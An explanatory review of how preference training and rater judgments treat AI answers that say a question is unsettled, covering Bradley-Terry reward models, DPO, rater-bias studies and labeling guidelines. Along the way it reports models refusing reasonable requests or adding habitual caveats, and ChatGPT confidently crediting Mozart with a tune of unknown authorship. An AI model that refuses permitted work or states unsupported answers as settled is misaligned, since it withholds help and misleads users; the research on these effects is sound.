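# How preference training treats answers that leave a question open

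## What counts as leaving a question open, and how preference training works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then on examples of good replies, and then on comparisons, in which a person or another language model marks the better of two answers to the same question. This comparison stage, called preference training, strongly influences how a chatbot's answers sound, including how confident they sound.

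Some questions have no settled answer, and a model answering one honestly has to say so. That reply can look unfinished next to one that names an answer. If the people comparing replies tend to pick the one that looks finished, preference training may teach models to give definite answers to questions they should leave open. Researchers have tested parts of this suspicion, mostly with milder expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, but", "I don't know") and much less often with "nobody knows".

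### Unresolved answers and their neighbors

An *unresolved answer* explains that a question isn't settled and gives what is known about it, but no verdict. A *closed answer* gives a verdict as if the question were settled. For example, nobody knows who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". It was in print by 1761, and Mozart wrote a set of piano variations on it some twenty years later. A reply that gives these facts and says the composer is unknown is an unresolved answer, while "Mozart composed it" is a closed answer.

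"I'm not sure, but I think it was Mozart" is a *hedge*. It expresses doubt but still gives an answer. (Some papers call such wording a weakener, and wording like "I'm sure it was Mozart" a strengthener.) "I don't know" gives no answer, but it reports only that the speaker lacks one, and a reader could reasonably suppose that a music historian would know. "Nobody knows" is a much stronger claim because it covers everyone. Someone asked for the birthday of an obscure town councillor may be right to say "I don't know" but would be wrong to say "nobody knows", since the councillor knows it.

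A *clarifying question*, such as whether the user means the tune or the words, can be sensible here because the words have a known author. But if the user replies "the tune", the question is still open. A *policy refusal* declines a request because of rules about safety, copyright and the like, whether or not an answer exists. A *vague answer* ("The melody has deep roots in European musical tradition") avoids a verdict without indicating that the question is unsettled. A *survey of views* that avoids a verdict, such as "Some people credit Mozart, others a French folk song", comes closest to leaving the question open. It may list opinions accurately, but it doesn't state where the evidence stands, so a reader cannot tell an open question from a settled one that some people get wrong.

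Much of the research measures *abstention*, a broader category that covers declining to give a definite answer either because the model does not know it or because nobody could determine it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention and used an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to grade responses, to decide whether each reply abstained. The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The benchmark does not study policy refusals, but its grading rules count clarifying questions, replies that present several perspectives, and even approximate answers with a disclaimer about the model's training cutoff. An answer that leaves the question open would also count, so a high abstention score alone does not show that a model ever said "nobody knows".

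### Six situations that call for abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues sorted their questions into six situations, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

| Situation | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | A documented answer that people commonly agree on; further details would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | A true assumption behind the question | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
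| Stale | Recent information; events since training may have changed the answer | What is the current audience score for the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? |
| Subjective | A standard that holds regardless of who is asking | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | A needed fact in the material supplied | What does the University of Chicago hold every February? (The accompanying passage mentions no February event.) |
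| Underspecified intent | A clear sense of what the user means | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

"Answer unknown" is the central case here, where the model, the user and the experts all don't know the answer. Some other questions can be settled. The user can name the team or supply a fuller passage, a web search can find the audience score, and a correction settles the question about Orwell and Tom Sawyer. A subjective question has no single answer because two people can answer it differently without either being wrong.

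Even this category is a mixture. Kirichenko and colleagues include in it questions about the future and unsolved problems, but also requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as translating an audio file, where "nobody knows" would be absurd. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the central case with a dataset called SelfAware. Yin, Sun and colleagues objected that many earlier "unanswerable" questions only lacked context and would become answerable with more of it. They collected 1,032 questions from websites such as Quora, all judged unanswerable by three annotators, and classified a random sample of 100. Of these, 25 had no scientific consensus (such as whether we are alone in the universe), 23 were philosophical, 27 were matters of personal preference, 15 asked people to imagine the future, and 10 were mathematical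 problems with too many variables. So even in a collection made for this purpose, an expert would call only somewhere between a quarter and a half of the questions open.

### Two hard examples

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested early versions of ChatGPT for *In ChatGPT We Trust?*. Asked who composed the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune, ChatGPT replied that Mozart did. Mozart was about five when the melody first appeared in print, so a good answer can firmly rule him out and still leave the question open. The definition excludes only a verdict on what the user asked, which here is who composed the tune, so an unresolved answer can include any number of other confident statements. A reply that treated Mozart as one of several candidates, just to sound open-minded, would be worse.

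More broadly, the same study found that ChatGPT recognized 26.63% of the unanswerable questions when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 14.29% on GPT-4. But 356 of the 410 unanswerable questions in the full collection came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the passage supplied lacks the answer, so these rates mostly concern missing context rather than questions whose answers nobody knows. The Mozart reply does not point to preference training as the cause of the mistake. Mozart's name often appears next to this tune in writing, and a model could learn the mistake from ordinary text.

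The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case for the definition. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is roughly that for a certain kind of problem with many constraints, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. In September 2026 it was still one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), and specialists were hearing rumors that the AI company OpenAI had a proof. OpenAI released the proof on October 6, with a certificate for the proof-checking software Lean, as the computer scientist Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The statement "The Unique Games Conjecture is open" therefore stopped being true early that week.

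Saying that a question is open is thus a factual claim, and it can go out of date. For a model whose training data end before October 2026, the question has moved from "answer unknown" to "stale" without any change in the model. Without a search, the best such a model can do is say that the question was open when its training data ended. Preference labels can also go out of date. A rater who in 2025 preferred the response that called the conjecture open was right, but training on that label today rewards a false statement.

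A model that declared the conjecture true in 2025, before the proof, would have turned out to be correct, but Aaronson says many specialists doubted it at the time. OpenAI released other results the same day as the proof, including a solution to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, which asks, roughly, whether a quantum computer could perform any quantum operation efficiently if it had the right classical function to consult. Aaronson, who posed the problem with Greg Kuperberg, writes that most researchers expected the answer to be no, but it was yes. A model that followed expert opinion and answered no would have been wrong. It therefore makes sense to judge an answer that leaves a question open by the public evidence on the day the model gives it, and to give no credit for a lucky guess.

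### From preference pairs to a trained model

Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method relies on comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often record their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of points, which makes a tie impossible. For training, developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or a loss. A rater who slightly prefers a closed answer to an unresolved one may then produce the same label as a rater who finds the unresolved answer useless.

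The label is also relative. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. If both responses settle an open question, one of them is still labeled "chosen". Developers prefer pairs that come from the model being trained or closely related models, so if those models seldom leave a question open, raters have few chances to reward an answer that does.

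A *reward model* turns such labels into a score for any response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

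To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model predicts the labels. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. Suppose raters compare a closed answer with an unresolved one many times and choose the closed one in 73 cases out of 100. The average loss is then lowest when the closed answer leads by about one point. A split of 60 to 40 would give a gap of about 0.4. The reward model gets the raters' labels without their reasons. Raters may correctly mark down "nobody knows" on questions where somebody does know, but the reward model can learn to score that wording low even on questions where it is true.

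In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without a brake this can end in strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

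where x is the prompt, y a response, π(y|x) the probability of that response under the model in training, π₀(y|x) its probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. Mathematically, the best possible π gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the closed answer scores one point higher and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. With β at 1, the unresolved answer's share of the two falls from 50% to 27%, which matches its share of the raters' votes. With β at 0.5 it falls to 12%, and with β at 0.1 to less than one in 20,000. In principle, then, a moderate preference among raters can almost eliminate a kind of answer from the model's output. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

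*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The formula for the best π, turned around, expresses the reward of a response as β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

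Developers can compute this from the language model's own probabilities. If the labels are biased against answers that leave a question open, the language model learns that bias directly, and researchers have no separate scoring model to examine.

Human preference data are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000), and many teams use AI judges instead of people to compare the responses and produce the labels. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

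In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the response instead of a rater judging it. For instance, the program may compare the final number in a solution with the known result, and the reward usually depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. Developers often add this stage last. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, was trained on example replies, then with DPO, then with RLVR. An open question has no known result to check against, so it doesn't fit naturally into RLVR. If this stage makes a model more inclined to close questions, the cause must be something other than raters' preferences.

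### The claim in four steps

The suspicion about preference training amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. Raters, whether people or AI judges, mark unresolved answers down when a closed answer is the alternative.
2. Reward models trained on those labels learn to give unresolved answers lower scores, including on questions that no rater has seen.
3. Optimization passes the penalty on, so that the language model writes fewer unresolved answers. (In DPO this happens together with step 2.)
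4. The trained model closes questions that it should leave open.

Lambert lists several other biases in preference data and warns that they pass easily to the final model. They include favoring long answers, favoring answers that agree with the user, and letting the opening of a response decide the comparison. The last bias could count against an answer that opens with "nobody knows".

But any of these steps can fail. Raters may reward honest doubt if their instructions ask for it. A reward model may respond to length or formatting, and answers that express doubt may just tend to be shorter. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may keep the effect small. Step 4 can also be true without the other three, because a model can learn to close questions from its original training text or from RLVR. A chatbot that credits Mozart with the tune is therefore evidence for step 4 but not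 for the first three steps. An experiment in which raters dislike "I'm not sure" is evidence about step 1, and only for hedges.

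## Whether human raters mark down expressed doubt

Preference datasets offer a first test of step 1 because they record choices that raters have already made. If raters dislike doubt, hedges should appear more often in the answers they rejected than in the ones they chose. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted hedges in both groups across four datasets used to train a public reward model. Like most research on raters, their count mainly concerns hedges, not answers that leave a question open.

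### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the texts raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose plain text, with neither hedges nor strengtheners, 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. These raters therefore preferred plain statements to expressions of certainty, and liked expressions of doubt least.

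The preference against hedged texts is small. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the percentages imply that a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a score gap of roughly 0.12 points, compared with a full point for a 73-to-27 split. Optimization could still enlarge the effect. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 would in theory cut the hedged answer's share from a half to a little under a quarter.

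Some of these labels may not have come from people. Three of the datasets hold human judgments: OpenAI's comparisons of WebGPT answers, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations. The fourth is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that machines produced at least part of it. Zhou and colleagues treat all four as human judgments and give one set of percentages for the whole, so it is unclear how much the fourth dataset contributes to the result. The summaries are also an odd place to look for a bias against doubt, since a hedge in a summary may come from the original text.

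The comparison is also observational, since nobody asked raters to choose between versions of the same answer with and without a hedge. Hedged answers may lose because they are worse, and Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine chatbots give some support for this. On multiple-choice questions, the chatbots' answers were right 32% of the time when they contained a hedge and 53% when they contained a strengthener. If the texts in the datasets follow the same pattern, a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject hedged answers more often. The researchers' list of hedges from those chatbots also includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is closer to abstention. A rater could mark that down simply for leaving the question unanswered.

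Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied seven datasets without deciding in advance which traits to look for. Their method turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference down into a few recurring features, and a language model reads sample pairs and describes each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so accuracy should matter less here than in Zhou and colleagues' count.

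| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a chatbot comparison site) | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of giving a direct answer | −14% |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10% |
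| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8% |
| Reddit (forum replies) | Gives a definitive answer | +8% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1% |

A figure of −14% means that a response's predicted chance of winning is 14 percentage points lower when it has the feature than when its rival does, roughly 43% against 57%. Except in Community Alignment, these effects are larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but several of the feature descriptions combine doubt with something else. A response that "deflects" has failed to answer, and raters may object to that rather than to the doubt. Results from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, hint at this. Its raters favored definitive answers over "hedging or refusing" (+9%), but on a separate feature they slightly favored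 tentative over assertive language (+3%). The +3% may be noise, but it would make sense if refusals accounted for much of the +9%.

On topics such as abortion and religion, PRISM raters marked down both responses that asserted definitive opinions and responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage with the topic in a balanced way. That is encouraging for answers that lay out what is known without giving a verdict, although most of these topics involve subjective questions rather than ones whose answer is unknown.

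Zhou and colleagues' count already included HH-RLHF, so the two results are not independent. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these data may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

None of the listed features describes a response that calls a question unsettled. Raters may still care about this, but the method can detect only differences that recur across many pairs, and such responses may be too rare to be detected.

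### Plain answers pass for confident ones

Raters' preference for plain statements may not be harmless, even though such statements make no claim about confidence. Zhou and colleagues tested how people interpret them by asking 25 participants in the United States to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each participant saw 106 hard questions about the capitals of countries, along with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The capital never appeared, so participants had little except the wording to go on.

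Participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time when an answer opened with a strengthener such as "I'm certain", 86% when it opened plainly, and just under 10% when it opened with a hedge. A plain answer therefore sounds almost as sure as one with a strengthener. If preference training removes hedges, even without adding strengtheners, the answers will still sound confident to readers.

Low reliance on an answer doesn't necessarily mean a low rating, since someone who hears "I'm not sure" and looks the answer up has made good use of the hedge. In a further version of the game, with 25 new participants, Marvin gave full answers and hedged only when wrong. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. They saw the result after each of the 50 rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly all the strengthened answers and almost none of the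 hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the correct decision 97% of the time on average.

In two other groups, Marvin expressed the wrong level of confidence in its answers five times in the first 20 rounds. Players who saw it give wrong answers confidently averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin had become reliable. Players who saw it hedge on correct answers did worse at first, averaging 66%, but recovered to 98%.

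Hedges were valuable in this game because players saw the results and had points at stake. A rater who compares two answers only once may never learn that the confident one was wrong. But Zhou and colleagues did not ask the players which answers they preferred, so the game can't show whether the same people would have labeled the hedged ones "rejected".

### Assertive writing and missed errors

To try to separate the effects of tone and content, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, added hidden instructions to the requests they sent to five language models. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain response, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one, and two more varied the complexity of the language. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group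 of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was.

Assertiveness and quality ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Responses written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality ratings. The crowdworkers also missed many mistakes in confident text. They marked factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative responses, while the researchers found them in 24.6% of a sample they checked themselves. The crowdworkers marked errors most often in the cautious responses, at 7.1%, although the researchers found the fewest there, at 12.5%.

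That sample had 300 responses for each type of error, or about 60 per instruction, and Hosking and colleagues checked them themselves, so the percentages are rough. They also noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is still wide, which gives assertive answers an undeserved advantage if preference labels are meant to reward accuracy.

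The correlation with quality is harder to interpret, because the cautious instruction changed much more than tone. The models were told to sound unfamiliar with a topic, and they often acted as if they were. They refused in 24% of responses with this instruction, compared with 3.5% without a special instruction. For example, a model called Command 52B was given the cautious instruction and asked how to make sloe gin. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, and explained how to make regular gin instead. A person who wanted the recipe would rate this reply low however it was worded.

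In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings of 900 responses with separate judgments of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake did. They point out that anyone can spot a refusal, whereas checking facts takes effort. They excluded refusals when they compared error rates in the tone experiment, so refusals do not explain why crowdworkers missed errors in assertive text. They do not say whether they also excluded refusals when calculating the 0.68 correlation.

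It is also unclear whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or good responses simply seem more assertive. When the researchers showed crowdworkers a response to a different request, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it, although the researchers had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently affected their other judgments, and a good one may likewise make a response seem more assertive. Some of the tasks also call for assertiveness, since a product description is supposed to persuade. The relationship also varied between models. At the same quality rating, Command 52B's responses were less assertive than Llama 2's.

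None of the three tasks was about open questions, and it isn't obvious how raters would classify an answer like "nobody knows." The instructions for marking errors allowed a model to refuse an impossible request, so that answer should not have counted as an error when it was true. But the people who rated quality had no such guidance. They were told to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each response. A rater who expected a name could easily treat "the composer is unknown" as a refusal.

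### Doubt about oneself and uncertainty about the question

The cautious instruction asked for a speaker who doubts their own knowledge. A speaker can also be sure of what they know and report that the matter itself is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated these two cases in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. In some studies the event was a sports game later that day, and the advice was always good because it drew on betting markets.

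Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how participants rated advisers who expressed uncertainty in different ways. Some advisers predicted that the Chicago Cubs would win, and others put "I am not sure" in front of the same prediction. Participants rated the "not sure" advisers lower. Other advisers included the uncertainty in the prediction itself, saying that the Cubs had a 57 percent chance of winning or were "more likely" to win, or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. Participants rated this advice as highly as definite predictions, or higher. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty.

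Gaertig and Simmons provide the best evidence that people do not dislike uncertainty as such. They conclude that advisers gain from sounding confident but not from pretending to be certain. An answer that leaves a question open seems able to get that benefit, because it can report with complete confidence that the question is open: "The tune was in print by 1761, and no known record names its composer." That sentence expresses no doubt about the speaker, and Hosking and colleagues' third group might even have rated it as assertive.

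Gaertig and Simmons's results may not apply to answers that leave a question open, because all the uncertain advice they tested still helped participants make a prediction. A 57 percent chance of winning favors the Cubs, and a range of 20 points rules out most scores. An unresolved answer may not favor any option, and Gaertig and Simmons did not test advice of that kind.

The other reason is that everyone knows a game's result is uncertain beforehand, so a definite prediction is easy to recognize as overconfident. But a rater who asks about a famous tune may assume that any good encyclopedia names the composer. To that rater, "nobody knows" can sound like a grand way of saying "I don't know", and the rater could give it the same lower rating.

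Whether a phrase expresses the speaker's doubt or describes uncertainty in the question also doesn't always predict how people react to it. Gaertig and Simmons found one exception to their pattern, in which participants disliked it when confident advisers qualified their advice with "probably", even though the word describes the game just as "more likely" does. Zhou and colleagues' results for individual phrases don't consistently fit the distinction either.

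| Opening of Marvin's reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's more likely it's" | 48% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. Phrasing doubt impersonally did not help, since "It's not entirely clear" did no better than "I'm not sure". Openings that leaned toward an answer did much better, whether they were personal ("I think") or impersonal ("It's more likely"). Participants seem to have wanted some indication that the answer was worth using. Capitals are a poor test of impersonal doubt, though, because a country's capital is rarely an open question. The table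 also has no equivalent of "nobody knows", because every opening leads up to an answer.

### Newer studies of AI answers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked more at how people use hedged answers than at which answers they prefer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration (2026)* compared AI partners that expressed doubt during a shared task with ones that did not. When the AI hedged on exactly the turns where it was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns, which had no hedges, hardly changed. When the AI hedged based on its own estimate of its uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong turns but also 13 correct ones, and the changes in acceptance were no longer statistically significant. Hedges help people most when they are accurate, and a rater who has seen many misplaced hedges may have good reason to dislike them.

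Other user studies suggest that people can come to appreciate doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarizes a study in which a first-person "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. In another, appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, satisfaction and better performance than badly judged confidence did. That result counts against a simple version of step 1, in which people always prefer the confident answer, but it concerns only uncertainty that is expressed appropriately. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes from earlier research that people's reactions depend heavily on how an AI phrases its uncertainty, and people disagree widely about what even "very confident" means.

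Instructions can also change what raters reward. For *MetaFaith* (2025), researchers asked raters which of two versions of an assistant better conveyed its uncertainty, and told them to ignore the answers' correctness and length. The raters' choices can show which expressions of doubt people find natural or useful. But because these raters were told to focus on uncertainty, their choices are a poor guide to what raters do when asked only to pick the better answer.

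*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used a similar task but came closer to testing open questions, because it drew some of its questions from SelfAware, Yin and colleagues' collection of unanswerable questions. However, raters again compared two versions of an assistant on how well they expressed uncertainty, rather than choosing between a reply that left the question open and one that answered it.

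No published study appears to have directly tested whether raters prefer a verdict to a statement that nobody knows. A suitable experiment would use questions that experts agree are open and pair each with two replies of about the same length, containing the same facts. One reply would end with a verdict and the other would say that nobody knows. Telling only some raters beforehand that the question is open would show whether people dislike the missing verdict itself or simply don't believe that the question is open.

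## When a lower rating for an unresolved answer is a mistake

Raters often seem to mark down expressions of doubt, but that alone doesn't mean they're biased. Their task is to choose the better answer, and a correct, definite answer usually tells the user more than one that leaves the question open. If someone asks who wrote the words of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", a careful paragraph about how hard it is to trace old poems would deserve a lower rating than "Jane Taylor".

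A model can also write "It's uncertain" to avoid work, since the phrase fits almost any question and requires no knowledge of the subject. If raters rewarded it without checking, preference training would teach models to use it everywhere. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic already add caveats out of habit, even when the right answer is simply yes or no. This is one user's impression, and it concerns hedges and quibbles rather than unresolved answers. Horn also wonders whether training rewarded the caveats, which would be the opposite of penalizing doubt.

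This defense assumes that a correct definite answer is available and that the rater can recognize it. If the question is open, a definite answer only adds a claim nobody can support. If the question has an answer but the model got it wrong, "I don't know" would have been better, but a rater who can't spot the error may see only that the other response answers the question. Such missed errors are probably common, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the factual errors in authoritative text.

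In both situations the rater is missing a fact. How the developer organizes the labeling partly determines whether the rater finds it and what they do if they don't.

### Written guidelines

Some developers already tell raters to reward honest uncertainty. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) publishes the guidelines behind a set of 7,118 preference pairs from NVIDIA. Raters should prefer a response that "expresses uncertainty" if the question has no definitive answer, and one that challenges a false premise. A rater who follows these guidelines and knows that the tune's composer is unknown will choose the unresolved answer over "Mozart".

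Other rules in the same guidelines could lower the unresolved answer's rating. Raters rank responses by how well they follow instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order of priority. If the user writes "Just give me the composer's name", an answer that names Mozart follows the instruction and the unresolved one arguably doesn't. Incomplete answers count as less correct than complete ones, and an answer without a name can look incomplete. Raters should also penalize irrelevant extra information and choose the shorter response when two are otherwise tied. An unresolved answer that explains what is known about the tune will usually be longer than one that names Mozart.

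The rule on uncertainty also doesn't distinguish hedges from unresolved answers. "I'm not sure, but I think it was Mozart" and "The composer is unknown" both express uncertainty, so the rule gives a rater no reason to prefer either, and the rater may choose by completeness or length instead.

The bigger difficulty is that raters have to know the question is open. The guidelines instruct them to search the internet when unsure about correctness, which should help. But a search can seem to confirm a definite answer within a minute, especially when many pages repeat the same mistake. Establishing that nobody knows the answer takes longer, because the rater has to find a reliable source that says so or rule out the proposed answers.

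A rater's mistake can have a large effect on the reward model. Raters should mark a response as "much better", the strongest preference, when it is correct and the other isn't. The loss function for Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best reward model gives a "much better" label three times the weight of "slightly better". This strengthens the reward for saying that a question is open when raters know that it is, but it strengthens the penalty just as much when they wrongly believe that Mozart wrote the tune.

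*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA dataset with more than 40,000 samples, used guidelines somewhat more favorable to unresolved answers. Overall helpfulness comes first in the ranking, but a response to an impossible request can get the top helpfulness score without doing what the user asked, if it gives useful context and reasons. A good unresolved answer fits that description. Raters should also "generally" prefer a response that addresses a false premise, an ambiguity or the lack of a definitive answer. A model that declines to name the winner of a recent tournament because its training ended too early loses no points if it explains this correctly.

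However, Wang, Zeng and colleagues also told raters to skip many of the questions where unresolved answers matter, including questions about events after July 2024, tasks beyond the models' abilities, and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. There are good reasons to leave each of these out, but a reward model trained on the remaining pairs has fewer examples of appropriate doubt to learn from. Raters can still label open questions in history and science, but the quality of those labels depends on whether raters recognize that the questions are open, which a written rule can't guarantee.

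### Forced choices and unstable ratings

A rater who can't tell whether a question is open might reasonably want to say so, but the HelpSteer2 raters couldn't. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't rate two acceptable responses as equally good. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look closely at small differences. That probably works well when one response is better. But a rater who lacks the fact that would decide the matter has to choose on some other basis, such as which response looks more complete.

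Filtering the labels can also remove a correct judgment. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best. Suppose four raters believe that Mozart wrote the tune and mark the closed answer as "better", while a fifth looks it up and marks the unresolved answer as "much better". The fifth judgment would be discarded as an outlier. If the raters were more evenly divided, the researchers might discard the whole pair. They dropped 10% of the tasks because the three closest judgments were too far apart, and a further 22% of the samples because the average rating was close to zero.

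This filtering raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. It removes careless labels, but it treats the only rater who checked the same way as a careless one. Pairs easily pass the filter when most raters share a misconception.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that forced answers and time pressure can produce labels with no real preference behind them. They base this on decades of survey research, in which people often answer questions they have no opinion about and adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the results. Their own analysis measures how consistently the same person rates the same thing. It does not compare raters who had a tie option with raters who didn't, or vary the time available.

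Researchers looked for similar prompts that one person had rated more than once in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference, and that in 14 others the raters had made up their minds on the spot. Because the researchers picked these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't measure how common each kind of inconsistency is among raters.

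One of the 44 cases comes close to an open question. Someone asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the model gave a neutral reply. The same person rated that reply 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the time. Raters may see an unresolved answer in the same two ways. The Kanye West question is subjective, though, so "nobody knows" would not have been the right reply.

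Inconsistent rating doesn't by itself penalize answers that leave a question open. Suppose attentive raters choose the closed answer 73 times out of 100, but a third of all the labels are coin flips. The closed answer then wins only about 65 times out of 100, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from about 1 point to 0.6. Random labels make the other raters' preference look weaker, whichever answer they prefer. They cause a bias only if the raters who are guessing favor one kind of answer.

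Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Nobody seems to have checked whether inconsistent raters also favor closed answers. They plausibly do, since an answer with a name in it is easy to accept without much thought, but we can't tell from the existing data because both datasets record scores rather than choices between a closed and an unresolved answer.

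### What raters believe about the model

Raters may also judge a response by what they think the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. One group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but either faster or more cautiously.

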